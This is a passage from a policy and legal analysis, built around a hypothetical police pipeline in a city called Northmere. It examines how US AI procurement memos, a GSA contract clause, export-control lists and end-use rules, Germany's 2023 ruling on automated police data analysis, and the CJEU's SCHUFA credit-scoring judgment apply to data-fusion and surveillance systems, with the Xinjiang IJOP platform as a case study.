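M-25-22 can cover a whole product, which only partly makes up for the narrowness of M-25-21. AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, reproduces the contract terms. Agencies must protect privacy and their rights in government data, avoid dependence on one vendor, and keep the ability to test the system regularly with data the vendor has not seen. These terms apply to any AI system an agency buys, apart from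 the exclusions above. The terms that deal with harm to the public, such as compliance with the minimum safeguards, apply only to high-impact uses, and for those M-25-22 refers back to M-25-21. An agency could therefore require a vendor to submit a whole pipeline to performance tests while declaring that the pipeline's only AI function has too little influence to need an impact assessment.

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them. ELITE became operational in June 2025, so its contract is probably an older one, which M-25-22 would cover only after such a renewal or extension.

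The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has since written its own clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used the broad statutory definition of an AI system, which includes software with AI integrated into it. After contractors objected to the draft's scope, among other things, GSA published a revision on 17 June that covered only large language models processing government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026).

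The final version keeps that limit. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is "a material feature", and the model receives or produces government data. It does not apply if the government neither requires nor uses the language-model function. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking, so the text may change again.

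The clause is wider than M-25-22 in one respect but much narrower for pipelines. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, some of which M-25-22 would exclude as common commercial products. The table applies all three texts to versions of Northmere's pipeline that a federal agency buys as a single product under a new GSA contract.

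| Version of the pipeline | M-25-21 (use) | M-25-22 (purchase) | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model copies addresses, people set all weights and points | Address copying, and perhaps the steps that use it | Whole product | Applies if the language model is a material feature |
| Clerks type the addresses, Splink estimates the weights | Linkage, and perhaps the steps that use it | Whole product | Does not apply |
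| Clerks type the addresses, a trained model sets the points | Scoring, presumed high-impact | Whole product | Does not apply |
| Clerks type the addresses, people set all weights and points | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The clause therefore covers the pipeline in which AI plays the smallest part in judgments, but not the one in which a trained model scores people. This scope makes more sense given that GSA wrote the clause mainly to protect government data from the companies that run language models. Its duties fit that aim. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. They must also warn the government within seven days of a material change that makes outputs noticeably more biased or less truthful. The clause does not require them to audit a points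 rule.

To protect the government, however, GSA adopted an idea that M-25-21 lacks, that harmless records can become sensitive when someone combines them. Its clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, singly or in the aggregate, reveal how it works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. The clause gives no equivalent protection to a resident whose rent arrears and arrest record end up on the same map.

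## Export controls: listed items, assembled systems and end uses

If Northmere's vendor sells the same pipeline to a police force abroad, export law also applies, and it usually does not matter whether the software contains AI. Licensing depends on whether the item is on a control list, which country it is going to, who will receive it and, under some rules, what they will do with it. These tests could in principle cover a whole data-fusion pipeline, including the hand-written points rule that the OMB memoranda did not cover and the AI Act probably does not, but in practice most of them apply to single items.

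### How a control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List, the main US list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department keeps a separate Munitions List for military items. Many entries on the Commerce list, and most of the EU's equivalent, come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries coordinate their controls.

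According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the Commerce list has ten categories, such as computers or sensors, and each has five groups, such as equipment or software. An entry's number combines the two, so 5A001 is telecommunications equipment. Items that US export rules cover but the list omits are labelled EAR99, and most of them can go to most countries without a licence. A listed item may not need one either. Each entry gives reasons for control, and a chart shows which countries each reason applies to.

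Shotguns illustrate the method. In eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online edition of the text, the controls on a shotgun change when its barrel is shorter than 18 inches, and again at 24 inches. An exporter and an inspector can each measure the barrel and get the same answer without knowing anything about the buyer. Governments can also agree on a barrel length even if they disagree about what counts as repression.

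BIS has a similar measure for computers, "Adjusted Peak Performance", a formula based on how many additions and multiplications they can do per second. Fusion software has no comparable measure. The customer decides after delivery how many databases it joins and how many people it covers. Northmere's linkage program compares 50,000 police records with a million residents, and the same copy could run on a whole country.

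Export controls can also depend on an item's buyer or purpose, not just its technical measurements. One crime-control condition on long-barrelled shotguns applies only "if for sale or resale to police or law enforcement", so the same gun can need a licence for one buyer and not for another. Another entry, 3A981, covers electronic devices that monitor and report a person's location to enforce restrictions on movement, so exporting an ankle tag to many countries requires a licence. Software that gets the same result from phones, number plates and checkpoints is not obviously a "device".

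The list has a rule to stop exporters from avoiding controls by splitting up an item. A complete rifle shipped in pieces as a kit still counts as a rifle, and a kit of parts takes the classification of its most restricted part. This works for guns because the parts are shipped together and make only one thing, whereas the parts of a police pipeline come from different sellers over many years and are each useful on their own.

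### Four entries that define a combination

In January 2020, BIS put a licence requirement on certain software for analysing satellite and aerial images, for every destination except Canada. The entry, 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network (a model widely used for recognising images) on geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are three-dimensional maps of a surface. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the software also had to do all four of these things:

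- let the user pick out objects, such as vehicles or houses, on a graphical interface, to collect examples
- reduce variation among the examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on the examples
- find objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern

The control applied only to software with all four features, so removing one was enough to avoid it. A developer could show the network each vehicle at many angles instead of standardising the rotation, and the software would no longer have the second feature but would be just as useful. Two firms could also sell the labelling tool and the training tool separately. A labelling tool that works on any photograph would be hard to describe as specially designed for geospatial training. The conditions were narrow because a broad entry would have covered much of the software that farmers, insurers and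 map-makers use.

The control has almost certainly lapsed. 0D521 belonged to a temporary series for items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers sensitive but has not yet placed elsewhere on the list. According to the BIS *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), an item can stay in the series for three years, or longer if a senior official finds that an extension serves national security or foreign policy. The US had proposed an international version of the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The supplement still contains the entry, but with an expiry date of 6 January 2023, when the software became EAR99 unless BIS renewed the classification or moved the software to another entry. The last amendment in the supplement's history is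 the extension of January 2022.

Entry 5A001.j, for internet-surveillance systems, comes closer to describing a data-fusion pipeline. It covers a system only if it works on a carrier-class network, such as a national internet backbone, where it analyses traffic at the application level, extracts selected content and metadata, and indexes what it extracts. The system must also be specially designed both to search by personal details, such as a name or phone number, and to map the relationships of a person or group. The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality.

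Wassenaar members agreed on this entry in 2013, but the US took until 2021 to adopt it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed it together with controls on hacking tools. Industry resisted strongly, according to the law firm Steptoe, which helped organise a coalition of companies on the issue. The adopted version took effect in early 2022, with a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations.

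Suppose one company sells probes that extract and index traffic, and another sells software that searches an index and maps who knows whom. Neither product has all the functions the entry requires. Some buyers would combine them for the purpose the entry describes, but telephone companies also have legitimate uses for the probe, and fraud investigators for the mapping software. The entry covers specially designed components, so a probe built only for such a surveillance system would still need a licence. Splitting the functions is therefore most likely to avoid the licence requirement when each product has other uses.

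Item 5A001.j requires a carrier-class network, which excludes most police pipelines. Northmere's pipeline joins registers and reads no internet traffic, so the item would not cover it even if it searched by name and mapped every tenant's relatives.

Radar is where a list comes closest to controlling fusion itself. One paragraph of entry 6A008 covers radar with data processing that can fuse target data from two or more dispersed radars within six seconds. It applies only if the fused result is better than any single radar of certain listed kinds could achieve. Fixed radars count as dispersed if more than 1,500 metres apart, and mobile radars always do.

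Such a rule is possible because combining sensors can improve accuracy by an amount an inspector can test. A radar usually measures distance well and direction less well. Two hypothetical radars might each have an error of 50 metres in distance and half a degree in direction. At 100 kilometres, half a degree is a sideways error of about 870 metres. If the second radar sees the target at a right angle to the first, its distance measurement corrects the first radar's sideways error. Together they locate the target to within about 50 metres in both directions.

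Dividing the functions helps an exporter less here because a separate software entry, 6D002, covers software specially designed for using listed radar. An exporter could still avoid the controls by making the fusion take longer than six seconds. A network of weak radars is a harder case because it may perform far better than any of its members yet no better than the listed radars used as the benchmark.

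Category XI(b) of the Munitions List controls items by their purpose and sets no numerical threshold. It covers electronic systems, equipment and software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collect, survey, monitor or exploit the electromagnetic spectrum, or analyse and produce information from it. The State Department temporarily added the words about analysis in 2015 because exporters might have read the earlier text as excluding intelligence-analysis software. In 2021 it extended the wording to 30 August 2026, so exporters now have to check which version is in force.

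Splitting a system into parts is a weaker tactic against this entry because analysis software can meet the description without the antenna that feeds it. The entry's weak points are the phrases "intelligence purposes" and "specially designed". A vendor who develops link-analysis software for bank investigators and later sells it to a spy agency can argue that neither phrase fits. The entry also depends on whether the data comes from the electromagnetic spectrum, as intercepted phone signals do but hotel bookings and rent arrears do not.

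### What "specially designed" means

All four entries contain the phrase "specially designed", which US export rules define in two steps. The first step is broad, and an item meets it if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the performance or functions that the entry describes. A part or piece of software also meets it if it is for use in or with a listed item.

The second step releases many of the parts that the first one catches, including screws, springs and wires. It also releases a part that is equivalent to one already in production for an unlisted product, and a part that its maker developed as a general-purpose item, with no particular product in mind. Documents from the time of development matter a great deal because manufacturers use them to prove what they had in mind.

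This release is sensible, because an ordinary hard drive would otherwise need a licence as soon as somebody designed a missile around it. BIS has also released some parts by name, including scope mounts and sling swivels for rifles. But a data-fusion pipeline consists almost entirely of parts that the second step releases. Database programs, servers and map displays are general-purpose products, and their makers developed them long before any particular police force bought them. The pipeline's power comes from the way somebody connects these products, and no exporter ships that connection as a part.

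### When one controlled part brings in the whole

Export law also has the opposite problem, where a small controlled part can subject a large and harmless product to US rules.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a product made outside the US comes under Commerce Department rules if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea, and some sensitive content has no minimum. Content counts as controlled if it would need a licence when exported to the same destination by itself.

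Suppose a Dutch firm builds a police platform worth $10 million for a customer in Asia. If it contains $3 million of US sensors that would need a licence for that country, the controlled share is 30% and US export rules cover the platform. Whether it then needs a licence depends on its own classification and on the buyer. With $2 million of such sensors, the share is 20% and the rules do not cover it. If the firm replaces the sensors with $9 million of US databases and servers that need no licence for that country, the platform is 90% American but still outside the rules, because only parts that need a licence count towards the controlled share.

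The State Department's rules have no such percentage. A Munitions List item normally stays under control even inside another product. Lawyers call this the see-through rule because regulators look through the finished product to the part inside. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million over its export of civilian airliners containing a small gyroscope chip that at the time needed a State Department licence.

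The see-through rule would bring Northmere's whole pipeline under export control if one part were a munitions item. The rule does not apply if all the parts are ordinary, however dangerous the pipeline is. Both rules depend on what a system contains rather than what it can do.

### Catch-all controls and what the exporter must know

Governments know that control lists miss some items, so they add catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. These controls can cover a database, but whether they apply depends on what the exporter knows, and the knowledge required varies considerably between rules.

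| Rule | Items | What triggers it | What the exporter must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Usually everything under US export rules, including EAR99 | A named company or agency takes part in the deal | Who the parties are; ignorance is no defence against a civil penalty |
| US rule on military end users in China | A selection of listed items, including many ordinary computers and programs that encrypt data | The item is for the armed forces, national police or certain others | That this is so, or that it is highly probable; or BIS has told the exporter |
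| EU dual-use regulation, Article 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | See below |

US rules treat exporters as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a refusal to look or a deliberate disregard of the facts. But a seller who supplies a distributor with a thousand servers may honestly not know that ten of them will go to a police data centre.

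Under Article 5 of the EU's 2021 regulation, an exporter needs a licence if a national authority informs it that the items are or may be intended for the harmful uses. If the exporter's own checks reveal that the items are intended for such uses, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also extend the duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect such uses.

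The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on Article 5 define awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, so knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. They also expect exporters to make enquiries. This gives exporters an incentive not to look closely, since those who investigate a buyer most thoroughly are the most likely to acquire a duty. The route through the authority partly corrects for this, but only if officials hear of the sale.

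For Article 5 to apply, the item itself must also be a cyber-surveillance item, meaning one specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. According to the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the item may have other uses. Ordinary video cameras in public places do not qualify because they do not take data from such systems.

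A complete platform for secretly profiling residents could well meet this definition, whether it used a neural network or a table of points. An empty database could not, even if the seller knew which police force would fill it and why. The EU control therefore depends partly on function, but it applies to each item as it is exported, so a company that exports the assembled platform may need a licence when three companies that export its parts separately do not.

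### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is one of the main systems that Chinese authorities use for mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the far-western region where the government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is the most detailed technical account. The organisation obtained the phone app that officials use to send data to the platform and receive instructions from it, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app. They could not log in or connect to the central servers, so they learned much more about the data the platform collects and the instructions it sends than about how it processes that data.

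The platform collects data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of phones and computers. It also takes in visitor records from residential compounds and schools, and details of parcel deliveries, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter the rest by hand during home visits, down to a resident's height and the colour of the family car.

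All of this is attached to national identity card numbers. Northmere had to use probabilities to work out which resident a police record described, but in Xinjiang the card number identifies the resident in most records. Xinjiang therefore hardly needs the matching step, which is technically the hardest in Northmere and the most likely of its hand-built parts to count as AI in the EU.

Much of the analysis appears to work as what Human Rights Watch calls "simple conditional statements". If the person driving a car is not its registered owner, the platform prompts an official to investigate the driver. It also flags people who use more electricity than normal, use a phone registered to somebody else, or leave their registered area without police permission. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the central system also uses more complex algorithms, but many of the flags it documented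 would not need them.

In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation, Kang (2025) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week of 2017, and that most of them were detained. An engineer who had worked for the regional government recalled superiors telling officers that "computers cannot lie". Administrators also questioned people and calculated risk scores, so human decisions were part of the process, but officers often followed the software's lists out of fear.

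None of the four combination entries fits this platform as Human Rights Watch describes it. It is not a radar, and it is not meant to train image software. It can search by personal details, as 5A001.j requires, and it analyses people's relationships, but most of its data come from checkpoints, meters and home visits rather than an internet backbone. Category XI(b) might cover a wifi-sniffing subsystem designed for intelligence work, but it does not cover records of electricity use. The entry for location-reporting devices also fits badly, although the platform and the checkpoints together act as what Human Rights Watch calls "virtual fences", restricting movement much as ankle tags do.

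Controls on the parties involved had a better chance of applying. The platform's supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, and HBFEC, another company that CETC then owned, wrote the app. Human Rights Watch notes that the US put CETC and HBFEC on its export-control list in August 2018, citing a risk to national security. The version of the app that Cure53 examined dates from November 2017, before the listing. A list of names can also miss parts of a business that is split among many companies. CETC has many subsidiaries, some of which do not acknowledge their connection to it.

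### American parts in Chinese police systems

AP's investigation drew on leaked emails, government blueprints, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Its central finding about Xinjiang is that IJOP ran on software based on i2, a program that helps investigators find connections among people and events. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed a Shanghai firm, Landasoft, to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft then built its own product, which AP identifies as the software behind IJOP. "The platform is developed based on i2," a project manager wrote in an email.

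That seems to conflict with Human Rights Watch's account, in which CETC's companies supplied the platform. The most likely explanation is that several firms built different layers of it, since Human Rights Watch examined the app and AP had a leaked copy of Landasoft's software. Dividing the work this way would be normal for a pipeline, and it makes it harder for a licensing officer in Washington to know what any one sale contributes to.

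The table lists the main components. The sales and replies come from Kang and from the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. The last column is a judgement about how the US rules described above apply to types of product, not to any particular sale.

| Component | Reported sales | Company's reply | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link analysis (IBM's i2) | IBM's agents sold it to Chinese police, including in Xinjiang, in the 2010s | IBM cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau | Probably not, as an item |
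| Databases and server software (Oracle, Microsoft) | Used in Xinjiang's policing systems | Oracle did not comment on the record; Microsoft found no evidence that it "knowingly sold" to the military or police for updates to the main national policing system | Generally not, as an item |
| Cloud software and storage (Dell, VMware) | Went to police, and to bodies supplying them with data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022 | Dell conducts "rigorous due diligence"; VMware's owner, Broadcom, did not comment on the record | Depends on the buyer |
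| Mapping software (Esri, IBM, Oracle, HP) | Helped build a police system that gives an alert when listed people leave an area | Esri denied involvement; HP did not respond | Generally not, as an item |
| Fingerprint systems (IBM, HP, VMware) | IBM worked on the national fingerprint database; police used HP and VMware products to compare prints | IBM never sold "fingerprinting-specific" products to the Chinese government in violation of US law; HP did not respond | Yes for fingerprint equipment; generally not for ordinary computers and software |

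IBM also told AP that it complied with all laws and export controls, past and present. It described any dealings with Chinese agencies as "old, stale interactions" and said that misuse of old systems was outside its control. Four practising lawyers quoted by AP said such sales might go against the spirit of US export laws, if not the letter. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade-law scholar at the University of Kansas, said the issues fell in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams" and stressed that more facts were needed.

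The fingerprint row accounts for much of the grey area. Crime-control rules that followed the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 explicitly restrict fingerprint recognition systems. Yet *The U.S. keeps warning about China's surveillance tech threat* (Burke, Kang and Tau, 2025) found that US companies could still sell gear to process, store and compare fingerprints. Holding fingerprint data doesn't make a storage array fingerprint equipment. For the mapping row, AP reports that the US curbed exports of mapping software to China in 2020 and that the restrictions are narrow. If this refers to 0D521, "narrow" still overstates their reach, because that entry was about training neural networks to recognise objects in images. A police map can sound an alarm when somebody crosses a county line without doing that.

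In October 2019, BIS put Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, many local police bureaus there and several surveillance companies on the Entity List. From then on, practically any US product for those buyers needed a licence, even a plain database. In June 2020, BIS broadened its rule on military end users in China to include the "national police". It is arguable whether that covers a city's police bureau, and the rule applies only if the exporter knows where the goods are going. A 2022 sale of storage to police in Xinjiang would therefore probably have needed a licence, whereas a sale to a telecom company that passed data to police in Tibet might not have.

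By 2019 the mass detentions had been under way for more than two years, and Landasoft had already copied what it needed from i2. To affect IJOP, a control would have had to cover analysis software around 2011, when IBM's licence to Landasoft looked like an ordinary software deal.

It is uncertain how much an early control would have achieved. Technology companies argue that restrictions push China to develop its own products, and Landasoft's copy is some evidence that it could. But engineers told AP that foreign software was irreplaceable during the build-up because of its performance and compatibility with existing American systems. Denying China that software might have delayed the platform and made it worse without preventing it.

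### Why surveillance systems stayed off the list

US officials have tried several times to list surveillance technology. In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on controlling "biometric devices" and "integrated security systems". The second phrase would have described assembled systems, but the administration ran out of time. BIS asked for comments again in *Advanced Surveillance Systems and Other Items of Human Rights Concern* (2020), this time about facial recognition and other biometric surveillance. Lawmakers introduced bills to extend the Tiananmen restrictions to newer policing technology in 2006, 2007, 2009, 2011 and 2013, but all failed.

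Under an October 2020 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) considers whether an item could enable human-rights abuses, including surveillance, when it reviews a licence application. This review happens only if the exporter has to apply for a licence, and a seller of unlisted software to an unlisted buyer does not.

Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, began drafting a rule on surveillance gear in early 2016. Colleagues found the draft too complicated, and it did not advance. Wolf told AP that everyday items can be used for mass surveillance, that 99% of their applications are "perfectly benign", and that banning cameras able to read faces would "blow up international trade". Eric Hirschhorn, another former head of US export controls, made the same point about computers, asking whether to stop selling them to China because one in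 10,000 might store data about a dissident.

These objections are strong against listing components but weaker against controlling the assembled system or its buyer, because a police platform that profiles a whole region has few benign customers. AP puts more weight on lobbying. It reports that technology and telecom companies and their trade associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists whose work included China trade bills. Both explanations are probably right, and a rule that is hard to write is also easier to lobby against.

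In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed export controls based on who the buyer was. Exports to "foreign-security end users", meaning police and security agencies, would have required a licence. The Bureau also proposed two new control entries for facial recognition. According to its summary, the police rule would have applied to every item on the Commerce Control List if the buyer was in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. For armed forces in those countries, the licence requirement would have covered unlisted items as well.

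Much ordinary software is on the control list only because it encrypts data. Under the proposal, supplying a Chinese police force with a database would have required a licence if its encryption put it on the list, but supplying an EAR99 program that ranked people by risk would not. The proposal would still have covered far more of AP's table than any list entry for facial recognition, because so much commercial software uses encryption. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the rules would slow business and drive away customers who posed no security or human-rights concern. AP reports that the proposal stalled.

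A buyer can also avoid importing anything by running software on a remote server. Export rules cover items that move, and US regulators have generally not treated giving a foreign customer this kind of access as an export of the software. Landasoft registered accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's Azure in 2018. Amazon told AP that the firm used very limited services for a brief period and not for the Xinjiang software, and Microsoft said it had deleted any Landasoft data. According to marketing material that Burke and colleagues found, Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers on the Entity List, use Amazon's cloud to offer networked surveillance abroad. Microsoft denied providing services to Hikvision, and Amazon did not respond on the record. Between September 2024 and September 2025, lawmakers tried and failed four times to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced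 AI chips through US cloud services. Those proposals concerned chips, so even a successful one would not have restricted the use of an ordinary cloud database.

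## Laws that attach to joining data or deciding about people

Some laws cover a data-fusion pipeline regardless of what its parts are or where they come from. They apply when an authority uses old records for a new purpose, or when a calculation effectively decides what happens to a person. Germany's constitution, the EU's data-protection regulation and a 1988 US statute all work this way. But their conditions are narrow in other ways, so one of them would come close to banning Northmere's pipeline, while another would impose few duties on it.

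### How Germany's Constitutional Court grades police analysis

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, Palantir's analysis platform, which its police ran under the name hessenDATA. A year later the state parliament added a legal basis in section 25a of the police act. It let officers run automated analysis on stored data to avert a danger to certain important interests, or to prevent serious crimes before any danger had emerged. Hamburg adopted a nearly identical provision in 2019 but never used it.

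According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), the judgment of 16 February 2023 on both laws, about 2,100 people in Hesse had access to the platform, and police used it in around 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them as a precaution. The platform automatically copied in law-enforcement files, data stored for future investigations, and the police case-management system, which also records witnesses, people who report crimes and drivers in traffic accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the judges that nobody in that system was "uninvolved", because anyone the police had recorded was involved.

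The Court held that such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data it uses (roughly, their control over what others do with information about them). Part of the interference is the reuse of data. The police need separate legal authority to use data for a new purpose, and if they first obtained it by an intrusive method, the new purpose must be important enough to justify collecting it that way again. Data that another authority collected counts as reused for a new purpose even if it is already stored on a police computer.

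This older rule, purpose limitation, dates from a time when officers linked files mostly by hand, which limited how much they could find out. Software removes that limit and can produce profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that manual searches could not. The Court therefore requires a further justification for the analysis itself. How strong that justification must be depends mainly on the kind and amount of data and on the methods the law permits.

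| Feature | Makes the intrusion lighter | Makes it more serious |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The police's own files | Files from other authorities, intelligence services or social networks |
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Victims, witnesses and bystanders |
| How files enter | An officer adds them by hand for each analysis | The platform takes them in automatically |
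| Search | Starts from a known person or fact | Looks for statistical patterns with no suspect in mind |
| Steps | A fixed number, after which a person must act | Each result automatically starts another match |
| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A rating of how dangerous a person is |
| Technique | A simple comparison that officers can check | A self-learning system, or a complex fixed program |

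AI matters only in the last row. A self-learning system makes the intrusion worse because it can create its own profiles of suspects, in ways officials may be unable to check. The judges add that a rigidly programmed system can also be too complex for its users to scrutinise. Using AI therefore affects how strict the requirements are, but they apply either way.

The Court then requires police to have stronger grounds for more serious intrusions. The last column applies the Court's grades of seriousness to versions of Northmere's pipeline.

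| Intrusion | Grounds the police need | Northmere example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state | The whole pipeline, with joined registers and points |
| Less serious | An identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if a particularly weighty interest is at stake | A search of police files on gun suspects and their close contacts for links to one dealer |
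| No separate intrusion | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough | Looking up one known suspect in the police's own files, or mapping gun crime without names |

An identifiable danger requires facts about the particular case, and general experience of crime is not enough. The facts must show at least what kind of event may happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, and the police must know enough about those people to direct the analysis mostly at them.

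### What the Court struck down

The judges struck down only the precautionary power, which accounted for most of Hesse's use. Neither law limited the data or the methods, so both had to meet the strictest threshold, and both failed. Hamburg's provision became void at once, but Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 under interim conditions. Officers there needed a concrete suspicion that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime, and reason to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They also had to give written reasons each time and leave out data from phone taps, undercover agents and similar sources.

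The power to avert a danger remained in force because the complainants had not challenged it properly, so the Court did not approve it. The Court also left open whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for self-learning systems.

The Court rejected two of the states' defences. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that its police would not use self-learning algorithms, but the judges found no significant difference between the two terms. The states also argued that their police did not use everything the law allowed, and could not yet do so with existing technology, but the Court judged the laws by what they permitted. In Hesse, for example, police apparently kept phone-location records out of precautionary analyses, but the judges gave little weight to a practice that no clear rule required. This matters for split systems because a provider can often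 narrow a system's legal status under the EU AI Act by describing its purpose narrowly, whereas in Germany only a clear legal limit reduces the assessed severity of the intrusion.

### Northmere in a German state

If Northmere were in Hesse, its pipeline would be a serious intrusion for several reasons. It takes in the benefits and housing registers, which other authorities compiled, and nearly all the people in them have nothing to do with guns. It also rates individuals by how dangerous they seem, which the Court singles out as particularly serious. All of this would still be true if clerks did the language model's work.

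The police would therefore need an identifiable danger to run the pipeline, but it is meant to find people they do not yet suspect. Running it across the whole city as a routine precaution would be unconstitutional. The police could use it in a narrower case, for example if an informant reports that two named men plan a shooting at a particular festival. Even then, they would need a written justification and a statute that authorises both the analysis and the use of rent records.

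The state parliament could instead write a lighter law that lets police search earlier. It would have to restrict the data and methods itself, and the Court requires it to rule out self-learning systems explicitly. In Northmere, a strict reading of such a clause would forbid the language model that copies addresses but permit the hand-written points rule, which would still face the separate limits on rating people. A court might well decide that the model is not "self-learning", because it does not go on learning while it copies. The judgment does not address AI in such a minor role.

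### State laws since the ruling

The judgment led to more police analysis, with a firmer legal basis. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of legislation by the federal government and the states, well beyond the two states that had lost. He notes that the Court had ruled on police data powers in almost three dozen earlier decisions, and that here too it asked for amendments without rejecting the tool outright.

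Hesse rewrote section 25a in 2023. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that the state would add a legal basis for its own system, VeRA, to the police act (Euro Security, *Herrmann*, 2023). The state parliament did so in 2024. VeRA and the equivalent system in North Rhine-Westphalia both run on Palantir software. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract for Palantir's software in March 2025, eight months before the state parliament passed the law allowing them to use it. Bills would also give the power to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police, according to Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026).

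Critics mostly accept the Court's scheme and object to how legislators have applied it. Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* that the judges explained in detail how to make analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases to include, and that legislators have made little use of this guidance. Rohrbach finds that the federal bills leave questions of discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

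Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that preparing data for analysis is itself a serious intrusion because it permanently pools data about suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders before anyone runs a search. The new powers set no time limits for the pool and no conditions for adding someone's data to it, and he considers them unconstitutional for that reason alone. If he is right, Northmere's joined registers would need their own justification even if the police never calculated any points.

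The 2023 judgment partly supports this argument because it treats both the joining of data and deletion periods as relevant. It also contains a counterargument, that searching many innocent people's data is less intrusive if the search takes seconds and a non-match has no consequences. But that reasoning applies much better to a comparison that leaves no stored data than to a pool of data that the police keep.

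The Court may soon have to decide some of these questions. Bäuerle reports pending constitutional complaints against two of the new laws. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a litigation group that helped bring the first case, filed a complaint against Bavaria's law in July 2025.

Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, writes that police analysis tools already regularly count as high-risk AI under the EU AI Act. That is plausible for a platform with trained models, but a pipeline of fixed rules could still fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. The constitutional requirements apply to both.

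### When a credit score counts as a decision

German constitutional law restrains the state, while private lenders come under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

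Credit scoring seems to offer a way around this. A credit agency calculates a score, and a bank uses it to grant or refuse a loan. The agency can argue that it does not make the decision, while the bank can argue that its own staff do, and that it could not explain the score because it did not calculate it.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, used the first of these arguments. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of the data. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. OQ complained to Hesse's data-protection regulator and then went to court, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

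In *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), the CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the lender makes a decision. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would lose their protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR.

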